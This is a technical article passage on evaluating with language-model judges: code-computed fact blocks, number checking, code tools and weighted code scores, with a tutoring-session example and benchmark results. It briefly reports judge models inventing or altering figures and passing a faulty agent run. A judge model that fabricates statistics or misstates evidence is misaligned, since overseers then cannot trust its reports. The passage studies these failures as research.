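The error on the fourth line stops the program if a message has an unknown speaker label. Without it, the program would silently skip those messages and the totals would be too low. The program then writes the fact block:

```
MEASURED FACTS
Code computed these figures from the complete transcript.
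Coverage: all 150 tutor messages and all 150 student messages.

A question message is a tutor message with at least one question mark outside quotation marks, so "Try the next step?" counts and "Tell me why." does not. A word is a string of characters between spaces that contains at least one letter or digit.

Message numbers               1-50   51-100   101-150   all
                               (1)     (2)      (3)     (A)
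Q  Question messages            41      33       19      93
R  Share of tutor messages     82%     66%      38%     62%
T  Words per tutor message      48      58       74      60
S  Words per student message    24      20       16      20

Not measured: the purpose of a question, whether the student's
answers were right, tone.
```

The coverage line matters because a model can't tell from a total alone how much of the text the total covers. An early version of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program put the heading "complete list" above a list after dropping some of its entries. They corrected the heading and added a note of how much of the log the totals covered. If the tutoring program could read only 140 of the tutor's messages, the fact block should give that number and identify the missing ten.

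The prompt also needs instructions for using the figures, for example:

```
Use these figures for every count, rate or trend, and add the
label, as in 38% (R3). Do not count for yourself. If you need a
figure that is not listed, describe what you saw and cite message
numbers. The figures do not settle the score. Read the messages to
decide whether a change helped or harmed the student.
```

A judge could then properly write this rationale:

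> The tutor asks a question in 62% of messages (RA), but the share falls from 82% (R1) to 38% (R3). The tutor's messages grow from 48 words (T1) to 74 (T3). The student solved a similar equation alone in message 96, but in messages 112 to 131 the tutor still works through the exercises without inviting the student to try a step. Score: 2 out of 5.

The figures show that the tutor asked fewer questions and wrote more, but the judge had to read the session to find that the student could have done more of the work. If the student had been practising alone in the last third while the tutor wrote detailed feedback, the same figures could have supported a score of four.

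### Telling the judge what the figures prove

*TermJudge* has unusually careful instructions of this kind. For each translated term, it gives the judge the document's other translations of that term, marks the most common one, and notes whether this is the term's first mention. The prompt states that these translations come from the system under evaluation, so they show how consistent the document is but don't prove that the French is correct. In another prompt, the judge must treat the supporting information as "support, never a verdict".

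The instructions also set the order in which the judge uses the facts. The judge accepts a translation as consistent at a first mention, because there is nothing yet for it to contradict, or if it matches the most common translation. If it matches a less common one, the judge has to look for a reason in the passage. The judge writes its justification before it chooses a label, so the facts can affect the verdict.

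If several judges examine the same log, they need the same explanation of it. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, inserts identical passages into several judge prompts, including one that explains the tags that mark interruptions in the conversation. The definitions of a question and a word could likewise go into every prompt for the tutoring sessions.

Papers differ on where to put the fact block. Hou and colleagues put it between the essay and the request for an analysis. Zhang and colleagues put the fixed explanation in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the input) and the measurements in the input itself. One reason to keep fixed text first is that providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if it is identical from one call to the next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp put the difference at about ten times. The rubric and definitions could therefore come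 first, followed by the transcript, the figures and the request for a rationale.

### Choosing how to present the figures

Hou and colleagues used raw counts, which rise with the length of the text. In the tutoring example, 93 questions at a rate of 62% might look better than 60 questions in 70 messages, a rate of 86%. A rate allows a fair comparison, but it can make very small numbers look more solid than they are, as when one question in two messages becomes 50%. Giving the count, total and rate together, as in "33 of 50 (66%)", avoids both problems. For rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a file without permission, the count matters more than the rate.

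Thirds reveal the decline in the tutor's questions that a single total hides, but very short segments would mostly show noise. If the tutor asked a question in each message with a constant probability $p$, the share in a segment of $n$ messages would typically differ from $p$ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 62%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points in a segment of 50 messages and 15 points in a segment of 10. A fall from 82% to 38% between segments of 50 messages is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. Segments that follow the stages of the lesson, such as explanation, guided practice and independent work, may be more informative than thirds if the transcript marks where each stage begins.

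The developer could instead mark each event where it occurs in the text. Uehara compared these options by giving the same model the same transcripts with pauses described in different ways. The model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.774 when the prompt gave overall pause statistics, and at 0.705 when it showed the length of each pause at its place in the transcript. The difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.15 to +0.08), and with 130 speeches the test could detect only fairly large effects, but there is no sign that marking each pause helped. This fits the earlier OOLONG finding that models gained little from having the correct category next to every item, because they still had to add the items up.

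A judge may not know whether 62% is high for a tutor. The developer can add a reference range, such as "the middle half of 400 earlier sessions fell between 45% and 70%." Zhang and colleagues did something similar by including typical cases and boundaries in the system prompt. The range has to come from comparable sessions, because a tutor preparing a student for an exam may ask fewer questions than one introducing a topic. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's rules for detecting faulty agent runs had a related problem. The rules found all 48 faults planted in artificial logs and raised no false alarms on clean ones, but on real logs the limit on tool use also flagged runs with good reasons to use many tools. Reference ranges may also anchor the judge's score.

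Hou and colleagues went further and told the judge in the prompt that higher values of the features "typically mean higher end score". This might help a weak model that would ignore the numbers without an explanation. It also encourages the judge to reward a longer essay for its length, even if the rubric doesn't mention length. For the tutoring session, neutral wording is safer, because fewer questions could be a good or a bad sign depending on what the student was doing.

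With very long logs, developers may want to replace most of the text with facts and a few excerpts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that, on tasks that required running totals, an agent did as well with a computed summary and its last five steps as with the full history and the computed total, at about a quarter of the cost. Those agents were carrying out tasks rather than judging, and the summary stopped helping on tasks where the order of events mattered. A judge that sees only excerpts may also miss changes that no feature measures. The full transcript is worth including if it fits in the context. Otherwise, the program should choose the excerpts by a fixed rule and describe the rule in the prompt, so that the judge doesn't mistake the worst passages for typical ones.

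### Checking the numbers after judging

A model can still write an incorrect rationale from a correct fact block, because models sometimes change figures they are given. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, cites a case in which a model received an altered drug dose and "corrected" it to another value. Solatorio proposes that the model label every number it takes from a data source. Ordinary code then uses the label to look up the source value and compares it with the model's number. Numbers that lack a valid label or have the wrong value count as unverified.

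The comparison can follow several rules. A drug dose may have to match exactly, while an economic growth rate may match after rounding. Solatorio also allows a tolerance if the sentence contains a word such as "about". If $v^*$ is the computed value and $\hat{v}$ is the value in the text, the number passes when

$$|\hat{v} - v^*| \le \max(\delta, \rho |v^*|),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ is a margin relative to the computed value. With $\delta$ set at 3 percentage points and $\rho$ at zero, "about 60%" passes for a true share of 62%, and "about 80%" fails. A bare "60%" fails too, unless the developer also allows rounding to the nearest ten.

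In the tutoring example, the checking program would extract every number from the rationale, including words such as "half" and "twice". It would set aside the score and the message numbers after confirming that those messages exist. It would then compare each labelled figure with the fact block. Some correct figures won't be in the block because the judge derived them, as in "the share fell by 44 points" (82 minus 38). For these, the judge should name both labels so that the program can repeat the subtraction.

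Accepting any number that resembles some combination of the facts would be a mistake, because the block's 16 figures form 120 pairs and a made-up percentage could easily match one of the differences by accident. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* describes a looser check for general use, in which code flags numbers that don't appear in the model's context and sends only those cases to a paid judge. This is a useful, cheap first filter, but it would be weak for a mathematics lesson, because the transcript is full of numbers and an invented count of 12 would probably match a number in one of the exercises.

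When a number fails the check, the developer can reject the judgment and run it again, or keep it and flag the number for a person to review. Deleting the number is not enough if the judge wrote its rationale before its score, because the false number may already have influenced the score. If the second attempt also fails, flagging is probably better than rerunning the judge until a rationale happens to pass.

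### What the check misses

The program can check a number but not the sentence around it. "The tutor asks a question in 82% of messages (R1) throughout the session" has the right figure and label, but it is false because R1 covers only the first 50 messages. One remedy is to have the judge write only the label and let the program insert the full description, "82% of tutor messages 1–50". This makes the prose clumsier, but if the judge then misstates the figure's scope, the sentence will obviously contradict itself.

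False claims without numbers are harder to catch. "The tutor increasingly asks questions" and "the tutor rarely asks questions" are both false in the example, but a number check would find nothing in either. The developer can define some words like these in advance. "Most" could mean more than half, "rarely" less than 10%, and "increasingly" a rise from each third of the text to the next. The program can then search for these words and ask the judge to add a label to each. No list will be complete, though, and the search would miss a phrase such as "keeps coming back to questions".

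A second language model could look for such claims and rewrite them in a form that code can test, such as "R3 is greater than R1". It would find more than a word list would, but it might misread some, so its results are estimates. Solatorio also says that checking numbers does not check reasoning, so a bad conclusion drawn from correct figures will pass.

### Telling the judge to ignore numbers

GraphAware takes the opposite approach in its *Bias-Resistant LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation Prompt*, which is for comparing two versions of a report on a criminal network. The judge must ignore all differences in counts, percentages and other numerical values, such as eight narcotics cases in one version and seven in the other. The stated reason is that the reports may still contain calculation errors.

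This is reasonable for a judge that cannot know whether seven or eight is right. It keeps the judge from preferring a version because its numbers look more precise. But a report with correct counts gets no credit over one with false counts, which is a serious omission when judging police reports.

The same prompt still requires the judge to count how often it preferred each version, calculate weighted scores from four ratings, and add a warning if one version wins more than 70% of the comparisons. Code could do all of this from the judge's ratings without error. If the data behind the reports is available, code could also check each count in the reports against it and add a line to the prompt such as "Version A: 14 of 14 counts match the database. Version B: 12 of 14." The judge could then take accuracy into account without checking any numbers itself.

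## Giving the judge a code tool

A judge with a code tool can measure something it notices while reading, even if the developer did not think of it in advance.

### What a code tool adds

If the judge of the tutoring session notices that the tutor has started answering its own questions, it could write a short program:

```
def answers_itself(text):
    after = text.split("?")[-1]     # text after the last "?"
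    return "?" in text and len(after.split()) > 20

print(sum(answers_itself(t) for t in tutor[:50]))      # 1-50
print(sum(answers_itself(t) for t in tutor[100:]))     # 101-150
```

If the program prints 4 and 15, the habit has become much more common. The judge can then read some of the fifteen messages to check whether the tutor was answering its own questions or just adding encouragement after them.

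The judge also computes only what the case needs. This saves almost no compute on word counts, but it matters for checks that use a lot of it, such as running a student's program or having a second model label every hint.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of judging as a loop. In round $k$, the judge has the original prompt and a record $s_{k-1}$ of all earlier rounds. It writes some reasoning $r_k$ and a program $c_k$. An interpreter $I$ runs the program and returns the output $o_k$, and all three go into the record:

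$$o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k,$$

where $\oplus$ means "followed by". The loop ends when the judge writes a verdict instead of another program.

For long texts, the developer should store the transcript where the judge's program can open it. A judge that had to retype the tutoring conversation into its program might change the text, and would need about 16,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues limited their judge's whole response to 8,192.

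### How it differs from injection

| | Injection | Code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the feature | The developer, before judging | The judge, while reading |
| Who writes the definition | The developer, once for all texts | The judge, again for each text |
| Repeatability | The same text always gives the same figures | Figures can change if the judge writes a different program |
| Cost | One run of cheap code and one call to the judge | Several rounds of reasoning, code and output |
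| Audit | One program to check | At least one new program for each measured verdict |
| Likely omission | A feature nobody listed | A measurement the judge never makes |

The judge's program and the fact block can define the same thing differently, which is easy to miss. The program above counts a question mark anywhere in a message, but the fact block ignores those inside quotation marks, so the judge can't divide its 15 messages by the fact block's 19 question messages and report that the tutor answered 79% of its own questions. Another run of the same judge might set the limit at ten words instead of twenty and get a different count. If a company compares a thousand sessions this way, some of the differences between tutors will come from the judge's programs.

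The judge also chooses what to measure after it has begun to assess the tutor. If its early assessment is negative, it may measure only habits that support a low score. A fixed fact block prevents the judge from choosing which figures are computed, although it can still choose which to quote.

Counts made with a code tool are easier to audit than a tally the judge makes by reading, because the log contains the exact program and its output. But the judge may write a new program each time, so a reviewer can't check one program for injection and then trust it for every session, as they could with a fixed program. The judge can also skip the tool and write "about 80%" anyway, so developers still need to check the numbers in the rationale against the program's output.

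### Adding tools to an existing judge

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to judges that compare two answers. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each answer, such as whether running code might help, and these determine which tools to use. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. If tools seem useful for only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.
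2. The system runs each selected tool. One splits an answer into single factual claims and checks them by web search. Another runs code and can write its own tests. A third uses the same code interpreter to check mathematics.
3. A language model reads both answers and all the tool results, then gives a preference and a rationale.

The last step resembles injection, because the model that gives the verdict receives finished results in its prompt. It gets only the final conclusion from the code tool, so a mistake in an earlier step could be hard to notice.

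Findeis and colleagues made three new data sets because judges already did very well on many existing ones. For long factual answers, they took 100 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o mini and added one to three errors to one answer in each pair. For difficult coding tasks, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For mathematics, they used 116 school problems that GPT-4o had got wrong. They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 problems.

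These are some of the results, as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the right answer:

| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard coding | GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard coding | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
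| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 88% | 93% |

The ArenaHard prompt has detailed instructions and requires the judge to write its own answer first. On factual answers, switching to this prompt improved the judge without tools by 15 points, and adding tools then improved it by only two more. It therefore makes sense to try a better prompt before adding a code tool.

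The coding gains are much larger, but the judges without tools did worse than chance. They tended to choose GPT-4's failed code over the correct solution, possibly because models rate writing similar to their own more highly. Running the code may have helped partly by counteracting that bias.

The results in mathematics were mixed. On the 116 school problems, the tool-using judges were right only about 56% of the time, and the ArenaHard judge without tools beat all of them. On simple coding tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise to these judgments.

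They also read 30 failures on general chat and safety tasks, which the tools were not designed for. In 9 cases the system chose the wrong tool. For example, it checked the facts in two answers to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one, when it should have preferred a refusal. In 18 cases the judge was wrong both with and without tools. Six cases fell into both groups, which leaves nine with other causes. The sample shows how tools fail when they don't suit the task, but not how often they fail on the coding or factual questions they were built for.

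Findeis and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the three-step procedure did not notably improve its accuracy on any of four data sets. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model also often failed to give its verdict in the required format. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current judge might use the same tools better.

Themis, an earlier system, is a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, usually to guide the training of other models. It could call a code interpreter and a search engine, but it needed a modified architecture and special training, so developers could not apply the method to closed commercial models. When Findeis and colleagues ran Themis on their data, it was right 48% to 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. They say their own set-up may have caused the poor result. Themis's code tool also relies on ready-made tests,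 which most of the data lacked.

### Training a judge to use code

Xu and colleagues argue that a judge has to learn when and how to use code. They trained TIR-Judge from two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using about 26,000 examples in which one answer was known to be better. The examples covered helpfulness, reasoning, coding, safety and following instructions. Some preferences came from people. For others, the researchers had open models write answers and checked them using code or known solutions.

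They used reinforcement learning, in which the judge tries each example several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score of an attempt is

$$R = R_c \times \bigl(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\bigr).$$

The correctness term $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge scores answers one at a time, it has to give the better answer a strictly higher score. The tool term $R_t$ is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls. The format term $R_f$ is 1 if the judge writes its verdict in the required form. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when $R_t$ and $R_f$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

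A correct verdict earns 1 if the judge's program runs cleanly and 0.1 if it crashes, while a wrong verdict earns 0 either way. However, a correct verdict still earns 1 if the program is irrelevant or the rationale misquotes its output.

On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the format term $R_f$ is 1 only if the judge does not use the tool. This condition is meant to prevent needless calls. But judging a tutor has much in common with judging general helpfulness, so a judge trained this way might learn not to count even when its rationale needs a rate.

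Three calls may be enough, because one program can compute many figures. The limit would be more restrictive for a judge exploring a long log step by step, where each new program depends on the result of the last.

TIR-Judge beat judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing two. Those judges had different training data and methods, so the difference can't all be attributed to code. To isolate the effect of code, Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data with code switched off. The version with code did better on reasoning and following instructions, while the text-only version did slightly better on chat and safety.

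### The same judge with and without code

The most relevant task for counting is IFEval, which consists of instructions that a program can check, such as using a letter a minimum number of times. Xu and colleagues tested three judges on it with and without code, before any TIR-Judge training:

| Judge | Task | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Compare two answers | 75.0% | 84.0% |
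| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score one answer | 63.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Compare two answers | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Score one answer | 57.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Compare two answers | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Score one answer | 55.2% | 49.8% |

Code clearly helped the strongest model. It made little difference to the small models when they compared answers, and it made them worse when they scored answers one at a time. Crashes explain little of this, since only about 5% of Qwen3-8B's programs had syntax errors. After training, the 8-billion-parameter versions of TIR-Judge reached between 78% and 86% on the same tasks. Small judges can evidently learn to use code, but a developer can't assume that they will use it well without training.

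The benefit is also narrow. On IFBench, which has many instructions that a program cannot check, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 69.3% to 68.5% when comparing answers. On RewardBench, a general test, it fell from 93.4% to 90.1%. Xu and colleagues report that the model sometimes kept calling the tool until it reached the limit on rounds, without giving a proper verdict.

One TIR-Judge example shows a fabricated statistic in a judge's rationale and how a program can prevent it. The task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Without code, Qwen3-8B found two Os in "MY DEAR FRIEND," which has none. It reported totals of 23 for the first letter and 20 for the second, though the subtotals it listed for the first add up to 26. It then preferred the second letter for having more Os, which contradicted its own totals. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60 Os and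 found that the second letter was not all in capitals, so TIR-Judge preferred the first.

Xu and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often judges make such errors. A fact block with two letter counts and a capitals check would also have supplied the right figures if the developer had known the requirement in advance. That is realistic when every answer follows the same instruction, but less so when each prompt sets its own rules.

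### Evidence from other tool-using judges

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies the tools used by 34 judges and finds that code and search are the most common. It also compares five judges that carry out explicit checks, not all of them with code, with three that only reason in text. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, TIR-Judge, one of the five checking judges, scored 83.7. The other four scored between 50.2 and 66.9, and the text-only judges scored 70.4 to 73.9. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, TIR-Judge scored 66.7 and the best text-only judge scored 67.7.

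These scores are a rough guide because the underlying models differ. You et al. also point out that such benchmarks only partly test how well a judge searches for evidence, because the judge compares fixed answers. Tools help more when the decisive evidence is outside the text.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 155 tasks and 516 agent logs. The judge could open the files, databases, documents or web pages that the agent had worked with. Its score was F1, which combines the share of its "success" verdicts that are right with the share of real successes it recognises. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 without tools.

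In a smaller test with other models, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools, although its scores on the two other kinds of task improved.

DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely chose the wrong tool. Depending on the type of task, 40% to 67% of its errors came from misreading a tool's output, and 11% to 54% from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one case, an agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge correctly found seven pairs of duplicates and found that one file of each pair was still in its old place. It considered the correct reading of the instruction, but decided that the agent's interpretation was "defensible" and passed the agent.

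These results concern the state of files and web pages, and say little about whether tools improve counts in a text.

### What happens with long transcripts

Most of the tests that compare judges with and without code use short answers. The factual answers in Findeis and colleagues' data are about five or eight sentences long, and a typical IFEval answer is something like a letter. The tutoring conversation has 300 messages. Code might help more there, because models count less accurately as the number of items grows. But the judge would also have to parse the transcript correctly and decide what to measure, which is harder than counting one character in a short text.

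Tests with long records exist, but they don't isolate counting. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) collected recordings of people doing computer tasks, with a median length of 121 steps. Each person recorded two similar tasks, and swapping their instructions produced recordings that looked competent but didn't do what the instruction asked. In one, the person drew a pentagon when the instruction required a triangle.

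A direct judge received the screenshots and actions in one prompt. A tool-using judge ran inside a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, and could choose which steps to inspect. The scores below are for the 528 hardest items and average the accuracy on successful and failed recordings, so guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | Direct | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
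| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% |

GPT-5.5 gained 12 points and became the best judge in the test. Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7, mostly because it accepted only 75% of successful recordings with tools, compared with 94% as a direct judge. This resembles the IFEval results, where Gemini gained from code and small Qwen models often did not. But the two setups differed in more than access to tools, since the coding agents manage the context differently and some direct judges saw several screenshots merged into one image. The evidence was also mostly visual, so a judge could do well without computing any rates.

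OOLONG tested an agent on a task closer to the counting problem, though the agent was answering questions rather than judging. It could search and run code but did worse than GPT-5 reading the game transcripts directly. No published test appears to have compared a fact block with a code tool using the same judge and the same long transcript.

Some evidence supports preparing a long log before the model explores it. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models find the faulty steps in logs of coding agents. Given the logs alone, three models reached F1 scores of 16 to 19 out of 100, and a lightweight version of the CodeTracer system reached about 19. The full system first uses code to parse the log into steps, then builds an index with a summary of each step. With the index, the same models scored 46 to 48, and GPT-5 used about 31,000 tokens per log instead of 59,000. The index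 helped the models locate errors, but the task did not test counting.

Extra processing by the judge can also use more tokens without improving accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared a simple judge with WebJudge, which assesses every screenshot in a separate call before it decides. With the same model, WebJudge used about 70,700 tokens per log and was right 87.6% of the time, while the simple judge used 3,500 tokens and was right 90.8% of the time. WebJudge does not write code, but a code-using judge that inspects a log piece by piece could use a similar number of tokens.

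Some developers already use such judges for long logs. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, a judge built on GPT-5.5 opens the agent's files and reviews the agent's steps over several rounds. One of the researchers also spot-checked every verdict against the log. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system that simulates students, instead uses a Python program to measure each simulated session and give the judge a fact sheet, specifically to prevent invented statistics.

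### Using both

A developer can put the features they expect to need in a fact block and keep the code tool for whatever the judge notices later. In the tutoring example, every session would have the same measures of questions and message length, and the judge would write code only to follow up on something like the tutor answering itself. The prompt can require the judge to define what it is measuring before it runs the program, and to describe the result as its own measurement.

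A more restricted tool would offer functions that the developer has tested, such as one that counts how many of a speaker's messages in a given range match a pattern. The judge would choose the pattern and the range, and the developer would decide how the code splits messages and handles quotation marks. This would prevent many bugs, but the judge couldn't make measurements that the functions don't support.

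The judge's programs can also be saved and reused. When CodeTracer has no parser for a log format, it writes one and saves it for later logs of the same kind. Similarly, a developer could review the measurement programs that judges write most often, test the useful ones by hand and add their results to the fact block.

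## Scoring measurable things without a model

The judge can get figures from a fact block or a code tool, but in both cases it decides how they affect the score. On a stricter view, code should score any criterion it can measure, and the judge should assess only the rest.

### The case for taking a criterion away from the judge

A fixed formula treats the same figure the same way every time and shows exactly how much each figure added to the score. A judge given a correct figure can still ignore it, misquote it or weigh it differently in each session. A judge with no criterion about questions also has less reason to invent a figure such as "about 80%", though it still could.

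Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, tested this division of labour on pairs of answers, where the task was to pick the one that followed the instruction better. Some of the worse answers broke only measurable requirements (length, format or keywords), and others broke only requirements of style or content. These are the shares of pairs that each method got right:

| Method | Measurable requirement broken | Style or content requirement broken | All pairs |
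|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for measurable requirements, judge for the rest | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Scores below 50% probably reflect ties, since a check that passes both answers can't rank them. The judge did worst on keywords and length, and Peng and colleagues suspect this is because it counts poorly. QwQ-32B is an old model, and a current judge would probably do better on short answers like these.

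The advantage of code was smaller when Peng and colleagues used the scores to train a model. The model trained on scores from both code and the judge followed 84.5% of the prompts in IFEval, compared with 81.7% when the judge checked everything and 74.7% when code checked the measurable requirements and nothing checked the rest. Leaving out the judge lowered the result much more than leaving out the code because about 78% of the requirements in the training data concerned things that the code could not measure.

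### Pass-or-fail checks

The simplest code score is 1 if the text meets a requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A model can help write the check without taking part in the scoring. In *VerIF*, Qwen2.5-72B wrote the checking programs, and the researchers read them and found almost no errors.

For the tutoring conversation, a company might require a question in at least half of the tutor's messages. The session passes with 62%, but its last third would fail with 38%, so the result depends on which part of the session the rule covers. The rule also ignores degree, since a tutor at 49% and a tutor at 5% would both fail. Such a check suits a requirement with a fixed threshold, such as a word limit, better than a habit that varies in degree.

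### Checking agent logs by fixed rules

Rules can also cover the order of events. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, introduce a language for rules about an agent's tool calls, based on a logic for statements about time. One rule might require that a citation eventually follows every search. Each rule has a weight, and the agent's compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

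In one of their examples, six rules have weights of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. An agent that broke only the rule with weight 4, which concerns the order of two tools, would score 13/17, or about 0.76.

An agent can have a high compliance score and still get the answer wrong, so a developer who cares about both compliance and correctness has to measure both. Across the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly with an average compliance of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B had an average compliance of 0.87 but answered only 43% correctly.

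Elkoussy and Perez also built a grounding measure, which tests whether an agent's answer rests on what the agent read. They used it on questions about where a function or class is defined in a collection of Python code. A program extracts every file path, function and identifier from the answer, except for about 60 common terms. The answer passes only if all of them appear among the files the agent opened and the names defined there. A file name the agent saw in a directory listing but never opened doesn't count.

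They compared this measure with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which saw the question, the log and the answer, and decided whether the log supported every claim. The grounding measure accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 logs, but this is barely better than chance because both rejected most answers (Cohen's kappa was 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

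Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the measure as necessary but not sufficient. Their own figures don't support this. If both accepted a share $x$ of the answers, the agreement is

$$x + (1 - 0.209 - 0.064 + x) = 0.776,$$

which gives an $x$ of about 2.5%. The judge must therefore have accepted about 4% of answers that the measure rejected, so it was not simply a stricter version of the same test.

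The grounding measure is good at catching answers from memory. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B listed three directories of the plotting library matplotlib, opened no file, and said a function was in the wrong file. The measure rejected the answer because the log contained no evidence for it. It also rejects correct answers from memory for the same reason. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B was right about half the time, and none of its correct answers passed.

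However, an agent that opens the wrong file and then names that file will pass, because the path appears in the log. A judge can catch this error if it has information about how the library is organised. Elkoussy and Perez rate the judge as better on well-known code and the measure as more consistent on obscure code.

Refusals pass too, since "I don't know" contains no names to check. When a stricter prompt told the agents to refuse if they lacked evidence, refusals made up 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers and 71% of Gemma-4-31B's. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would mistake these refusals for better grounding. Counting refusals separately would solve this.

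### Adding code scores to the judge's score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combine a general preference score with separate checks in a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y).$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is a reward model's score for answer $y$ to instruction $x$, and each $a_i$ is the result of one check. A language model chooses the set of checks $A_x$ that suit the instruction. The RewardAgent system has one check that uses a language model to compare facts and another that runs code to test measurable requirements. It sets all the weights to 1, and the paper leaves adjusting them for future work.

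With GPT-4o mini running the checks, RewardAgent chose the better answer in 72.5% of cases on average across three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. When Peng and colleagues replaced the code check with a single score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark, fell from 75.5% to 60.4%. These tests measured choices between answers and did not examine rationales.

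In the tutoring example, suppose the judge gives a score $J$ between 0 and 1 for clarity and warmth. Code gives a score $C$ for keeping up the questions, which is the share of messages with a question in the last third divided by the share in the first third, with a maximum of 1. The total is

$$S = (1-w)J + wC.$$

The tutor's questions fell from 41 to 19 over equal thirds of session A, so $C = 19/41$, or about 0.46. Suppose the judge scores this session 0.80. In session B, the tutor is less clear and the judge's score is 0.60, but the rate of questions holds steady, so $C = 1$.

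| Weight $w$ on questions | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The order changes when $w$ passes

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.54} \approx 0.27,$$

where 0.20 is A's lead on the judge's score and 0.54 is B's lead on the code score. Below that weight, the fall in questions lowers A's score without changing which session wins. Above it, the fall decides the comparison. Nothing in either transcript determines whether the weight should be 0.2 or 0.3. The company has to choose it, or fit it to scores from experienced teachers.

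The definition of $C$ matters as much as the weight. If the code scored the overall share of messages with a question, session A would get 0.62 whether its questions fell, rose or held steady, and no weight could make the total reflect the fall. The company could also multiply the two scores instead of averaging them, as *VerIF* allows. Session A would then get only 0.37, because a low code score pulls down the total however good the rest of the session is.

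It is also hard to stop the judge from considering a criterion that is scored separately. The judge still reads the whole conversation and may lower its clarity score because the tutor has begun to lecture. The sum would then penalise the same decline twice. Telling the judge to disregard the number of questions may help. The company can test this by checking whether $J$ still correlates with $C$ across sessions that teachers rated equally clear and warm.

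### Correcting the verdict afterwards

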